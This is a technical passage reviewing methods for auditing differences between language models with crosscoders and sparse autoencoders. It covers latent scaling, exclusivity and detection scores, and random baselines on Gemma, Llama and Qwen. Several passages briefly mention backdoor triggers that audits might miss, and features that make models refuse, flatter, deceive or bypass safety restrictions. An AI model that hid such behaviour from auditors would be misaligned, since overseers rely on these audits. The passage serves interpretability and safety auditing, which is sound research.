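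Minder and colleagues count a feature as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They expect even genuinely chat-specific features to have a reconstruction ratio somewhat above zero, because features overlap. They use shared features, which should have ratios near 1, as a comparison group.

These cut-offs still let some partly shared features through. A concept that the base model has at 10% of the chat model's strength would pass the error test. In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature would pass the reconstruction test if the base model used the concept on 30, rather than 60, of the feature's 80 tokens. A feature that passes both tests is therefore mostly specific to the chat model.

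### The test on Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The researchers called a feature chat-only if its direction in the base model was at most one-fifth as long as its direction in the chat model. By this rule, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. To compare equal numbers of features, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose directions were longest in the chat model relative to the base model.

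Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed the latent scaling test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped substantially with those of shared features, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. The features with the highest ratios also tended to have the lowest detection scores. At every cut-off the researchers tried, the BatchTopK list contained more chat-specific features than the L1 list. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and they found both errors in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma.

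The L1 crosscoder's longer list was therefore not evidence of better recall. But the norm rule may select too few features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where only 134 met it. An auditor who applied the same rule to both crosscoders would miss any genuine chat-specific features further down the BatchTopK ranking.

Latent scaling depends on the crosscoder's own reconstructions, so the researchers also tested whether the features affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the features capture what makes the chat model different, adding them should reduce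 the divergence.

The researchers split each list of 3,176 features into a top and a bottom half by decoder norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half removed 50% of the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the response, excluding the first token, while the bottom half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half removed more than the top half. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half removed nearly as much as BatchTopK's top half. This is good evidence that latent scaling identifies features that matter, and that decoder norm is informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder but not in an L1 crosscoder.

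Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Adding all of its features removed 78% of the divergence on the early tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried slightly more of the difference than the part it reconstructed. Correcting the labels improves precision, but it can't recover differences that the crosscoder didn't learn.

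The same team applied latent scaling to other dictionaries in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations. Both found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did. The autoencoder trained on the difference removed 88% of the divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and the team questions whether crosscoders should be the default tool. However, subtracting activations only makes sense when the two models share an activation space, so an auditor can't use this method to compare Llama with Qwen.

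### Why a DFC needs an outside test

The decoder norm is informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder because it is learned during training. In a DFC, the designers fix the norm in advance, so it is the same for every A-only feature, even if model B also represents that feature's concept.

A DFC can therefore produce the equivalent of either error. If a concept is strong in model A and weak in model B, an A-only feature may reconstruct it in A while the weak version stays in B's reconstruction error. If a concept is strong in both models, the DFC may represent it with an A-only feature and a B-only feature. BatchTopK discourages such pairs, but any shared concept that the reserved entries learn is mislabelled as exclusive.

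Minder and colleagues changed BatchTopK to select active features separately for each model, which removed its bias towards shared features. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but latent decoupling increased, and the number of features that passed the latent scaling test did not. They suggest that the bias towards shared features helps prevent spurious chat-only ones.

In this experiment, the extra flags brought no extra genuine features, so a longer list of exclusive features is not by itself a sign of better recall. That is a caution for the argument that an auditor should accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. The experiment isn't a direct test of the DFC, which reserves dictionary entries instead of changing how features compete to be active, and which did recover more exclusive concepts in the synthetic test.

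Latent scaling could check a DFC that compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. It doesn't work directly on Llama and Qwen, because a direction in Llama's activation space has no particular meaning in Qwen's. One possible extension is to keep the Llama feature's strengths and let the regression choose the direction in Qwen:

dB = Σ fi · yi / Σ fi²,

where yi now stands for Qwen's activations, measured from their average. A long dB would mean that Qwen's activations change in a consistent way when the Llama feature is active. But it would not prove that Qwen has the same concept, since related concepts often occur in the same text. The auditor would need to know how long dB typically is for features that are merely related.

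Low similarity between a feature's two directions is also hard to interpret across architectures. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained separately, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Their standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though the two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, which would cause misses in an audit. But separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so even a truly shared concept can have unrelated directions in the two models, and the low similarity does not establish whether the labels were wrong.

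Chaudhari and colleagues then required some features to be shared, sorted the dictionary's features by decoder norm, and counted 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Their cut-off is loose, because a feature counts as exclusive to one model even if its decoder vector for the other is up to 60% as long. They did not apply latent scaling, and they say that future work should check what the features mean. Until then, the counts are better read as numbers of candidate exclusive features.

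### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the exclusivity score to test features across architectures without relying on the crosscoder's dictionary. If both models share a feature, a researcher should be able to translate its direction from one model to the other and get the same effect by steering with it.

The translation uses model stitching. The researchers train an affine map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, and a second map in the opposite direction. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other.

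They then steer the source model with the feature's original direction and the target model with the translated one. They use three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and eleven steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude 4.1 Opus compares the two sets of responses and rates their similarity from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is

6 − similarity.

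A feature scores 1 if it has the same effect in both models and 5 if its effect does not carry over at all. The judge is told to ignore repetition and gibberish at high strengths, and to consider only whether the two models move towards the same subject or behaviour. The researchers checked 25 ratings by hand.

The comparison of the DFC with a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen used 500 Llama-exclusive, 500 Qwen-exclusive and 500 shared features from each design. Features were kept only if they were active, had an accurate written explanation and produced a recognisable steering effect in the source model. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored high, with a concentration at 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive features fell into two groups, with many more scoring 1. Shared features scored nearly the same in both designs.

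The DFC did better even though the sampling put it at a disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. Its exclusive features were a random sample of the reserved entries, while the standard crosscoder's were the 500 with the most extreme norms for each model. The two designs also scored similarly on shared features, so DFC features are unlikely to be harder to translate in general. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the result "some evidence" that the DFC is better at isolating exclusive features, which seems right. The comparison shows which design has more features that fail to transfer, but not why each one fails.

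### Other reasons for a score of 5

A translation can fail even when both models have the concept, possibly because the map is poor. Stitching minimises the average error over all activations, and a rarely active feature contributes little to that average. The map could therefore be accurate overall but translate a rare feature badly.

In one published example, researchers steered Llama with a feature for floating islands, and it described itself as a floating island resort. When they steered Qwen with the translated direction, it repeated variations of "the user is the user". The judge rated the behaviours as completely different, so the feature received an exclusivity score of 5. But Qwen's response looks more like a breakdown than a different behaviour, and is not evidence that Qwen has no feature for floating islands.

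Qwen produced similar repetition about "the user" with the translated versions of two other features, one for question-and-answer dialogue and one for legal language. This suggests that the translated directions may have something in common that is unrelated to the features. The method's formula offers a possible explanation. It translates a direction d as

W · d + b,

where W is the map's matrix and b its shift. The shift belongs in the translation of a complete activation vector, but a steering direction is the difference between two activation vectors, so the shift should cancel:

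(W · (x + d) + b) − (W · x + b) = W · d.

If the researchers' code follows the formula and b is large, every translated feature pushes Qwen partly in the same direction. Strong steering could also cause this repetition without that error. Steering Qwen with b alone, and with random vectors of the same length, would help distinguish these explanations.

A vague steering effect can also produce a high score, because the judge has no clear behaviour to look for in the second model. The filter removes features with no recognisable effect but accepts those with a pattern that is "not entirely clear". The choice of prompts also matters, since a feature for error messages in computer code may have little visible effect on an answer to "What's on your mind?".

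Jiralerspong and Bricken published a random selection of features that scored 5:

| Llama-exclusive features | Qwen-exclusive features |
|---|---|
| Hiking trails | Leap years and calendar systems |
| Severe winter weather | Django, a framework for building websites |
| Travel logistics | Software installation on Linux |
| Formatting in music journalism | Error messages in code |
| Connecting words in descriptions of database queries | The phrase "building materials" |
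| Phrases about changing "into" something | Dowries and marriage customs |

None of these has an obvious reason to exist in only one model, since both models can presumably discuss hiking trails and leap years. The main political features, such as CCP alignment and American exceptionalism, also scored 5. The score therefore can't separate the findings an auditor would care about from features for Django or winter weather.

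Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the prompts, the judge and the quality of the map, and call it a proxy. An auditor could measure how often the score is wrong by applying it to concepts that both models are known to share. For example, the auditor could identify a direction for the same simple concept in each model separately, confirm that both directions steer correctly, and test whether the map translates one into the other. Each failed translation would be an error in the test, and the auditor could use the failure rate to decide how much weight to give a score of 5.

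A second translation method would also help. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to check the crosscoder itself. Without using the crosscoder, they found steering directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour in Llama. To translate each direction, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with these averages produced recognisably similar behaviour. None of the three Llama directions closely matched a single crosscoder feature (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the method can translate directions that the dictionary doesn't contain.

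If this method reproduced the hiking-trail effect in Qwen, the original score of 5 would probably be due to a poor map. Success would count against exclusivity even though the method depends on the crosscoder, because a badly translated direction is unlikely to produce the right subject by chance. Failure would be only weak evidence for exclusivity because of that dependence.

### Safety features that appear in both exclusive sets

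Some of the features that the DFC labels exclusive to one model look like false positives even without a steering test, because the other model's exclusive set contains a similar feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features in both sets for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass safety restrictions.

The overlap extended beyond a few pairs. When the researchers had Claude select exclusive features that might matter for safety, it chose 60 Qwen features and 96 Llama features about violence, and 51 Qwen features and 35 Llama features about cybersecurity. These counts cover broad categories, so they don't show how many features are exact duplicates.

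Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the two models refuse prompts on these subjects in similar ways. They think the pairs may show that the crosscoder failed to match equivalent features. They also speculate that the models may produce the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms, with one dedicated feature in one model and several features in the other.

The pairs resemble latent decoupling, in which one concept has a separate exclusive feature in each model. They also resemble the "mirror features" that researchers saw when comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. But the evidence for duplication is limited because it relies on short written explanations of the features. Two features that both concern "violence" could represent different things, such as domestic abuse and battle scenes.

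A better test would compare when the two features are active. Minder and colleagues did this for their 109 pairs with a measure called activation divergence. They took the tokens on which at least one feature in a pair was above 70% of the pair's maximum strength, and calculated the share on which the other feature was below 30%. A divergence of 0 means the other feature was never below 30% on those tokens, and 1 means it always was.

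Activation divergence depends only on how strongly each feature activates, so it should also work on models with different architectures, as long as researchers align the tokens. If the Llama and Qwen hacking features had a divergence near 0, an auditor could reasonably treat them as one shared feature and remove both from the list. If the divergence were near 1, either the features would represent different concepts or the models would use the same concept on different text.

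The search for duplicates should include the shared part of the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken found other general safety features with no counterpart in the opposite exclusive set, including a Qwen feature for self-harm and a Llama feature for child safety. They note that the counterparts may be among the shared features.

The political features did not show this duplication. No Llama-exclusive feature represented alignment with the Chinese government, and no Qwen-exclusive feature promoted American exceptionalism. This supports the political findings in a way the exclusivity score can't, because features for unrelated everyday subjects also scored 5.

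### What "exclusive" means when both models know the concept

In response to doubts about exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken say they claim it only for a representation, so Llama may contain knowledge of CCP alignment without having a direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for it. They add that Qwen's direction corresponds to a difference in behaviour.

This is a reasonable definition, but it makes the term "false positive" harder to apply. Whether a flag is false depends on whether the auditor asks about the concept, the representation or the behaviour, as these examples show:

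| Feature | Does the other model know the concept? | Evidence that the representation is exclusive | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Probably | Effect did not transfer | Yes, on topics sensitive to the Chinese government |
| Django (Qwen) | Almost certainly | Effect did not transfer | None known |
| Hacking instructions (both) | Yes | Weak, because both exclusive sets have a similar feature | Both models refuse in similar ways |

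If "exclusive" means that the other model lacks the concept, all three features are probably false positives, including one of the DFC's most important findings. If it means that the other model lacks a linear counterpart, the Django feature could be a true positive. Under this second definition, a list of exclusive features could have high precision and still contain very little that an auditor can use.

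The definition also limits what the synthetic test implies about real models. Two real models may share a concept even though no single linear map connects their representations of it. The synthetic test has no such concepts, so its false positive rate doesn't indicate how many of them a DFC would flag as exclusive in Llama and Qwen.

The opposite case, in which two models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations, matters for recall. Many of the 109 pairs in Gemma seemed to be of this kind. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model refuse harmless medical questions by activating a refusal feature that the base model already had. The direction has the same effect in both models, so the exclusivity score would be 1, and an auditor who used the score as a filter would delete the feature. An auditor who used latent scaling would probably keep it, because that method measures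 whether the base model uses the concept on the same tokens.

Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that the model has started to use differently. A safety auditor would want to know about both, so a low exclusivity score is not enough reason to remove a feature from the list. The auditor should first check whether the two models activate the feature on the same text.

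## Features that match no concept, and what the detection score removes

Some false positives are shared features in the wrong part of the dictionary, which still represent something, but others match no concept. To catch these, Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the detection score, which measures how well a written explanation of a feature predicts the texts that activate it, though they say only that it "might" work. Filtering by this score removes features with no describable pattern, but it can keep features that match no concept by the synthetic test's standard, and it removes some real ones.

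### How a feature can match nothing

The simplest case is a dead feature, which never activates. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, about 6,550 of the DFC's entries (5.0%) were dead. Roughly 2,000 of the unused entries were in the two exclusive sets. If both counts use the same rule, the exclusive sets held 10% of the dictionary but about 30% of its dead entries. The researchers may have reserved more exclusive entries than training could use, but the weaker training signal that these entries receive could also explain the difference.

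Whether a feature counts as dead depends partly on the text used to test it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) examined a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens cut into pieces of 256, 15% of the features never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the figure was 5%. With text closer to the training data, it was 1% even in 256-token pieces. A feature that never activates on an auditor's sample may therefore respond to something the sample lacks, such as a rare backdoor trigger.

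A feature can also blend several concepts, as happens when the dictionary is crowded. Suppose a feature's direction combines two perpendicular concept directions, with the second weighted r times as heavily as the first. Its cosine similarity to the first is

1 / √(1 + r²).

A feature that blends two concepts equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each, which is below the cut-off of 0.8, so it matches neither. If it contains less than three-quarters as much of the second concept as of the first, its similarity to the first exceeds 0.8 and it counts as a match for the first despite the mixture.

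The cut-off also produces near misses. A feature with a similarity of 0.79 counts as matching no concept, while one at 0.81 counts as recovering the concept, though the two would probably behave almost identically. The cut-off rules out lucky matches, but a cut-off of 0.5 would too, since 0.5 is eight standard deviations above zero in the test's 256-dimensional space.

Features that match no concept may be very common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 concepts in a 100-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with 3,200 entries to find them. When all concepts were equally frequent, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three concepts at the 0.8 cut-off. When some concepts were much more frequent than others, as in real text, BatchTopK and two other designs recovered 7–9% of the concepts,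 almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK, an older rule that fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered far more, 99.9% in the first setting and 43% in the second.

This test is harsher than Jiralerspong and Bricken's because it has 32 concepts per dimension instead of eight. It did not include crosscoders, but the DFC also uses BatchTopK. The result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its entries match no concept, so we can infer little about how many of the DFC's features are real from the 81.7% of variance it explained.

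### Exclusive features that activate too often

Blended, or polysemantic, features tend to activate often because each of their concepts can trigger them. This would explain the tenfold gap in activation that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found between exclusive and shared features. Their designated shared features narrowed the gap and made the exclusive features easier to interpret, which supports the idea that crowding causes the blending.

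The same researchers also examined shared features whose directions in the two models were dissimilar, which may indicate that the models use a concept differently. These features tended to respond to specific contexts, and often to a single token, so looking for differences between models does not always produce features that activate frequently.

Activation frequency is a useful warning sign because an auditor can measure it without a language model, but a high frequency alone isn't enough reason to reject a feature. In the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the chat-only features activated mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. These markers appear in every conversation, so a real chat feature could activate often without blending concepts. Minder and colleagues describe the chat-only features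 as highly interpretable, and several concerned refusals.

A DFC should reduce crowding if it reserves enough entries, because exclusive concepts are then less likely to share one. If it reserves too few, the exclusive set may be as crowded as an ordinary crosscoder's.

### How the detection score works

Jiralerspong and Bricken compute the score with Delphi, an open-source library. They run a large body of text through both models and the crosscoder. For each feature, they keep the ten texts that activate it most strongly and mark the tokens responsible. Claude 4.1 Opus reads the marked texts and writes a short explanation of what they have in common.

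The same model then judges which of 20 texts fit the explanation. Ten of the texts strongly activate the feature, and ten are chosen at random. The detection score is the share of the 20 that the model classifies correctly. A feature counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8, or at least 16 correct answers.

The researchers do not say whether the ten activating texts given to the judge are the same ten Claude used to write the explanation. If they are, the score partly measures how well Claude summarised those texts, and new texts would make a fairer test.

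A judge that guessed at random would rarely reach 16. The probability is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%,

where the five numbers count the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. A judge that knew exactly half the texts were activating, and so always picked ten, would pass about 1.2% of the time. The DFC had 11,107 exclusive features in use, so guessing alone would pass about 66 of them in the first case and 128 in the second. Pure guessing is therefore not a major source of errors.

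Luck matters more near the pass mark. The table shows the probability of scoring at least 0.8 for different levels of accuracy that the judge would have over an unlimited number of texts, assuming its answers are independent.

| Long-run accuracy | Passes with 20 texts | Passes with 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 63% | 54% |
| 85% | 83% | 98% |
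| 90% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 texts, about one in four features with a mediocre explanation (70%) would pass, and about one in six with a good explanation (85%) would fail. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) formalises this by treating the detection score as an estimate of a long-run value. It proves the estimate is unbiased and approximately normal in large samples, so an auditor can calculate its margin of error.

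### Other ways to score an explanation

Before detection, researchers usually scored explanations by simulation. A language model read the explanation and predicted how strongly the feature would activate on each token, and researchers compared the predictions with the real values. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published two alternatives that required less compute, detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues, most of them from EleutherAI, developed these further and added others. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't.

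They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 texts, and measured how closely each score's ranking agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The costs are for 100 texts per feature, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for every method except embedding.

| Method | What the scorer does | Agreement with people | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
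| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Decides whether a whole text activates the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | Measures whether the explanation makes activating texts easier to predict | 0.34 | Not reported |
| Embedding | Compares numerical representations of the explanation and the text | 0.32 | About $50 |

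Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. An explanation that names the right word but leaves out its context can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. Jiralerspong and Bricken rely on detection alone for their interpretability threshold.

A passing score set in one study does not apply to another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an AI agent that investigated features matched Delphi's scores, while human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than both. The experts may have written worse explanations, but EleutherAI had already suggested that explanations people find useful might need a different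 measure.

### A clear explanation does not make a feature exclusive

The judge sees an explanation and some texts but is not told which model has the feature, so a shared feature that the DFC has put in an exclusive set will pass as easily as a real difference.

The detection score can improve a list only to a limited extent. In an invented example, a tool flags 160 features, of which 80 are real differences, 50 are shared and 30 match no concept, so precision is 50%. If the score removed all 30 and nothing else, precision would rise to 62%. If it also removed eight of the real differences, precision would be 59% and the auditor would lose a tenth of the real findings.

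Nobody has measured these effects for a DFC in the synthetic test, where the true answer is known. The test data are random vectors, with no text for a language model to explain, so Jiralerspong and Bricken could not apply the detection score to the false positives they hoped it would catch.

The closest evidence on real crosscoders comes from Minder and colleagues' two lists of 3,176 features. In the L1 crosscoder, the features that did worst in latent scaling also had the lowest detection scores, possibly because decoupling splits a concept between features in ways that are hard to describe. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, features had about the same detection scores regardless of their latent scaling results.

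Only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features met the rule for chat-only features. Many of the others were probably at least partly shared, yet they scored just as well, so a lack of mislabelled features to detect doesn't seem to explain the second result. A DFC uses BatchTopK, so an auditor should not expect a low detection score to reveal its mislabelled shared features.

Average scores don't resolve the question either. Jiralerspong and Bricken report average detection scores of 87.78% for the DFC and 87.77% for the ordinary crosscoder. If these averages cover the whole dictionary, the DFC's exclusive features make up only about a tenth of the features averaged. The overall score would be about the same if the exclusive features averaged 80% and the shared features averaged 88.6%.

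### High scores from random networks and random directions

Random baselines test whether a high score requires a feature that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, wrote explanations for them and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing but also by detection.

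In many settings the random models scored nearly as well as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced the vector for each input token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random models scored well because they still receive the same vector each time a word appears, which lets an autoencoder isolate that word. Features from the random models included one for "papers", one for "small" and one for "tasks". The "tasks" feature responded to the word both in text about online rewards for completing tasks and in text about the tasks of mitochondria.

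Such features correspond to something in the text, but the network has learned nothing about it. An auditor who finds an accurate explanation of one therefore can't assume it plays a part in the model's reasoning. The problem may be worse when two models divide text into tokens differently. A feature that tracks a token found in only one model's vocabulary could look exclusive, pass the detection test and reveal nothing about behaviour.

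Heap and colleagues cite contrary evidence from earlier studies, in which automated scores did separate random from trained single-layer transformers, and autoencoders extracted more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In their own results, the random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. They conclude only that high average scores are insufficient evidence that autoencoders succeed, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

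They also found that the entropy of a feature's activations over tokens did differ between trained and random models. This entropy is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and accurate explanations. An auditor could examine such features first, but deleting the rest would be risky because a backdoor may depend on a single trigger word.

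Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model (mainly Gemma 2 2B) intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the "soft-frozen decoder", each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They scored 200 features from each autoencoder, using 50 activating and 50 random texts for each feature. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal one.

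This bears directly on features that match no concept. If a direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, its similarity to any concept perpendicular to that starting point can be at most

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

A soft-frozen feature would usually match no concept by the synthetic test's standard unless its starting direction happened to resemble one. Chance resemblance is more likely in some of these experiments, because one of the researchers' two methods for choosing starting directions imitates the overall spread of real activations. Even so, the result suggests that features that fail the 0.8 rule can still have accurate explanations.

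The reason is probably that the two tests examine different parts of the autoencoder. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the detection score depends only on this. The decoder holds the feature's direction, which determines whether the feature matches a planted concept and what steering with it does. Supporting this explanation, Korznikov and colleagues found that only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 when they froze the encoder at random values. Random activation patterns therefore lowered the scores much more than nearly random directions, which barely affected them.

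Causal tests may not fill this gap. In a test that edits facts by changing selected features, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. That test can change many features at once, so it does not show that a single soft-frozen feature would steer a model cleanly.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the metrics, not passing judgment on sparse autoencoders. Their interpretability figures come from a single training run, and they do not claim that the figures apply to crosscoders. An auditor could run the equivalent check by training a DFC with soft-frozen exclusive directions. If nearly as many of its exclusive features passed the detection test as in a normal DFC, a pass would be poor evidence that the normal DFC had found a concept.

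A simpler control is to give the judge the wrong explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines cues in test data that let a scorer succeed without using the explanation. One automated scorer's detection score was about 0.80 with the correct explanations and 0.50, or chance, with explanations shuffled between features, so detection did depend on the explanation in that case. However, the paper warns that its scores do not measure explanation quality, because the test items still contained the cues.

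### Harder texts for the judge

Random texts make the judge's task easy, and EleutherAI calls such counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Its example is a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but few random texts contain the word, so a judge would still classify nearly all of them correctly.

Suppose a feature activates on one text in 10,000, while its explanation fits one text in 100 (these numbers are also invented). The probability that none of ten random texts fits the explanation is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the score would usually be close to perfect, even though only 1% of the texts that fit the explanation activate the feature. An auditor might then read that a feature concerns criticism of governments when it responds only to criticism of one government, and that difference could matter to the audit.

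Researchers have since built harder tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate articles for the texts that explanations are based on and the texts that test them, and has two language models judge each other's explanations. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses "near-miss" texts for half of its non-activating examples. The table compares the tests.

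| Study | Activating texts per feature | Non-activating texts per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 10, all near maximum strength | 10 random |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, ten from each tenth of the activation range | 100 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 50 of varying strength | 50 random |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 50, from all quarters of the range | 50 random, plus up to 50 that activate a similar feature |
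| *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* | 20, five from each of four strength bands | 10 with no activation and 10 near misses |

Jiralerspong and Bricken's test is the smallest and probably the easiest. Its small size reduces the computation needed to score 131,072 features, but an auditor could use a harder test on the exclusive features alone.

Similar features often receive the same explanation. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of annotations in which "plural nouns" is the explanation for 101 different features. It proposes discrimination scoring, which takes negative examples from the features that activate on the most similar set of texts. Each pair contains one of the feature's own texts and one negative example. The judge rates how well the explanation fits each text, and the score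 is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating.

The same paper suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share an explanation. An auditor should be wary of using this as a filter, because a dictionary can split one real difference into several narrow features, and the correction would push all their scores towards zero. Grouping features with the same explanation and reviewing them together would shorten the list without discarding the difference.

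### Texts from the whole activation range

Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can hide that it blends two concepts. For example, a feature that combines two perpendicular concepts, with the second weighted 0.9 times as heavily as the first, has similarities of 0.74 and 0.67 to them, so it matches neither. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data, a concept's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the feature's activation is proportional to how far the data point extends in its direction, the second concept alone can raise the activation to 0.67 at most. The first concept alone raises the activation above that whenever the concept's strength is above 0.9, which is a tenth of the time.

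If the first concept appeared a few hundred times, all ten of the strongest examples would contain it. In real text, a language model could use such examples to write an accurate explanation of the first concept, and the judge would test that explanation on similar examples. The feature would pass even though nearly half of what it represents is something else. A blend should be easier to detect with the score when its concepts are about equally strong, because the top ten texts would have no single theme.

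Paulo and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested explanations across the full range of activation strengths. Explanations written from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but were less accurate on texts that activated the feature weakly. Explanations written from the whole range covered more of these texts, but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The researchers note that testing only on the strongest texts would have hidden the problem.

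Even with texts from the whole range, a yes-or-no test ignores how strongly each text activates the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this with 80 synthetic features whose correct explanations were known. Each feature also had a false explanation, which described the same trigger but reversed which of two conditions activated the feature more strongly. The yes-or-no and fuzzing-style methods scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A method that predicts approximate strengths did so for 67, and the paper's own method for all 80. Yes-or-no scoring would therefore miss the error if a feature responded weakly to a broad subject and strongly to one dangerous case within it, and the explanation reversed the two.

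### Real features that fail the test

A stricter test removes more spurious features, but it can also remove more real ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that features with detection scores below 0.8 may represent valid patterns that are hard to put into words.

Some features are hard to describe from the texts that activate them because they mainly affect what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple theme. Its detection score was 0.6, so a pass mark of 0.8 would remove it. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that activates on assorted function words and punctuation, and promotes "her", "she" and related words. The language model writing the explanations could not find a pattern in the activating texts, but it wrote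 a better explanation when it was also given the words the feature promoted.

This is a serious weakness for safety audits, which look for differences in behaviour. A feature that makes one model refuse, flatter or deceive might activate in many situations that have nothing in common except its influence on the output.

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for such features. They steer the model with a feature, have a language model describe the effect, and then measure how much more likely the description becomes when a scoring model reads the steered text. If z is the description, the score is the average of

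log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text).

Features are compared only at equal steering strength, because strong enough steering makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. Intervention scores were higher for features from a trained autoencoder than for those from a randomly initialised one, and higher for real descriptions than for randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. An auditor who used intervention scoring on the features that fail detection could recover some that matter.

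Other real features fail because of the procedure. Paulo and colleagues used texts of 32 tokens, and expected their explanations to be poor for features that depend on longer passages. A real feature can also fail because of a single bad explanation. *DECODE* (2026) uses three independent explanations for each feature and measures how much they agree. An auditor could keep a feature if any of three explanations passed. If the judge were guessing, this would raise the pass rate only from 0.6% to about 1.8%.

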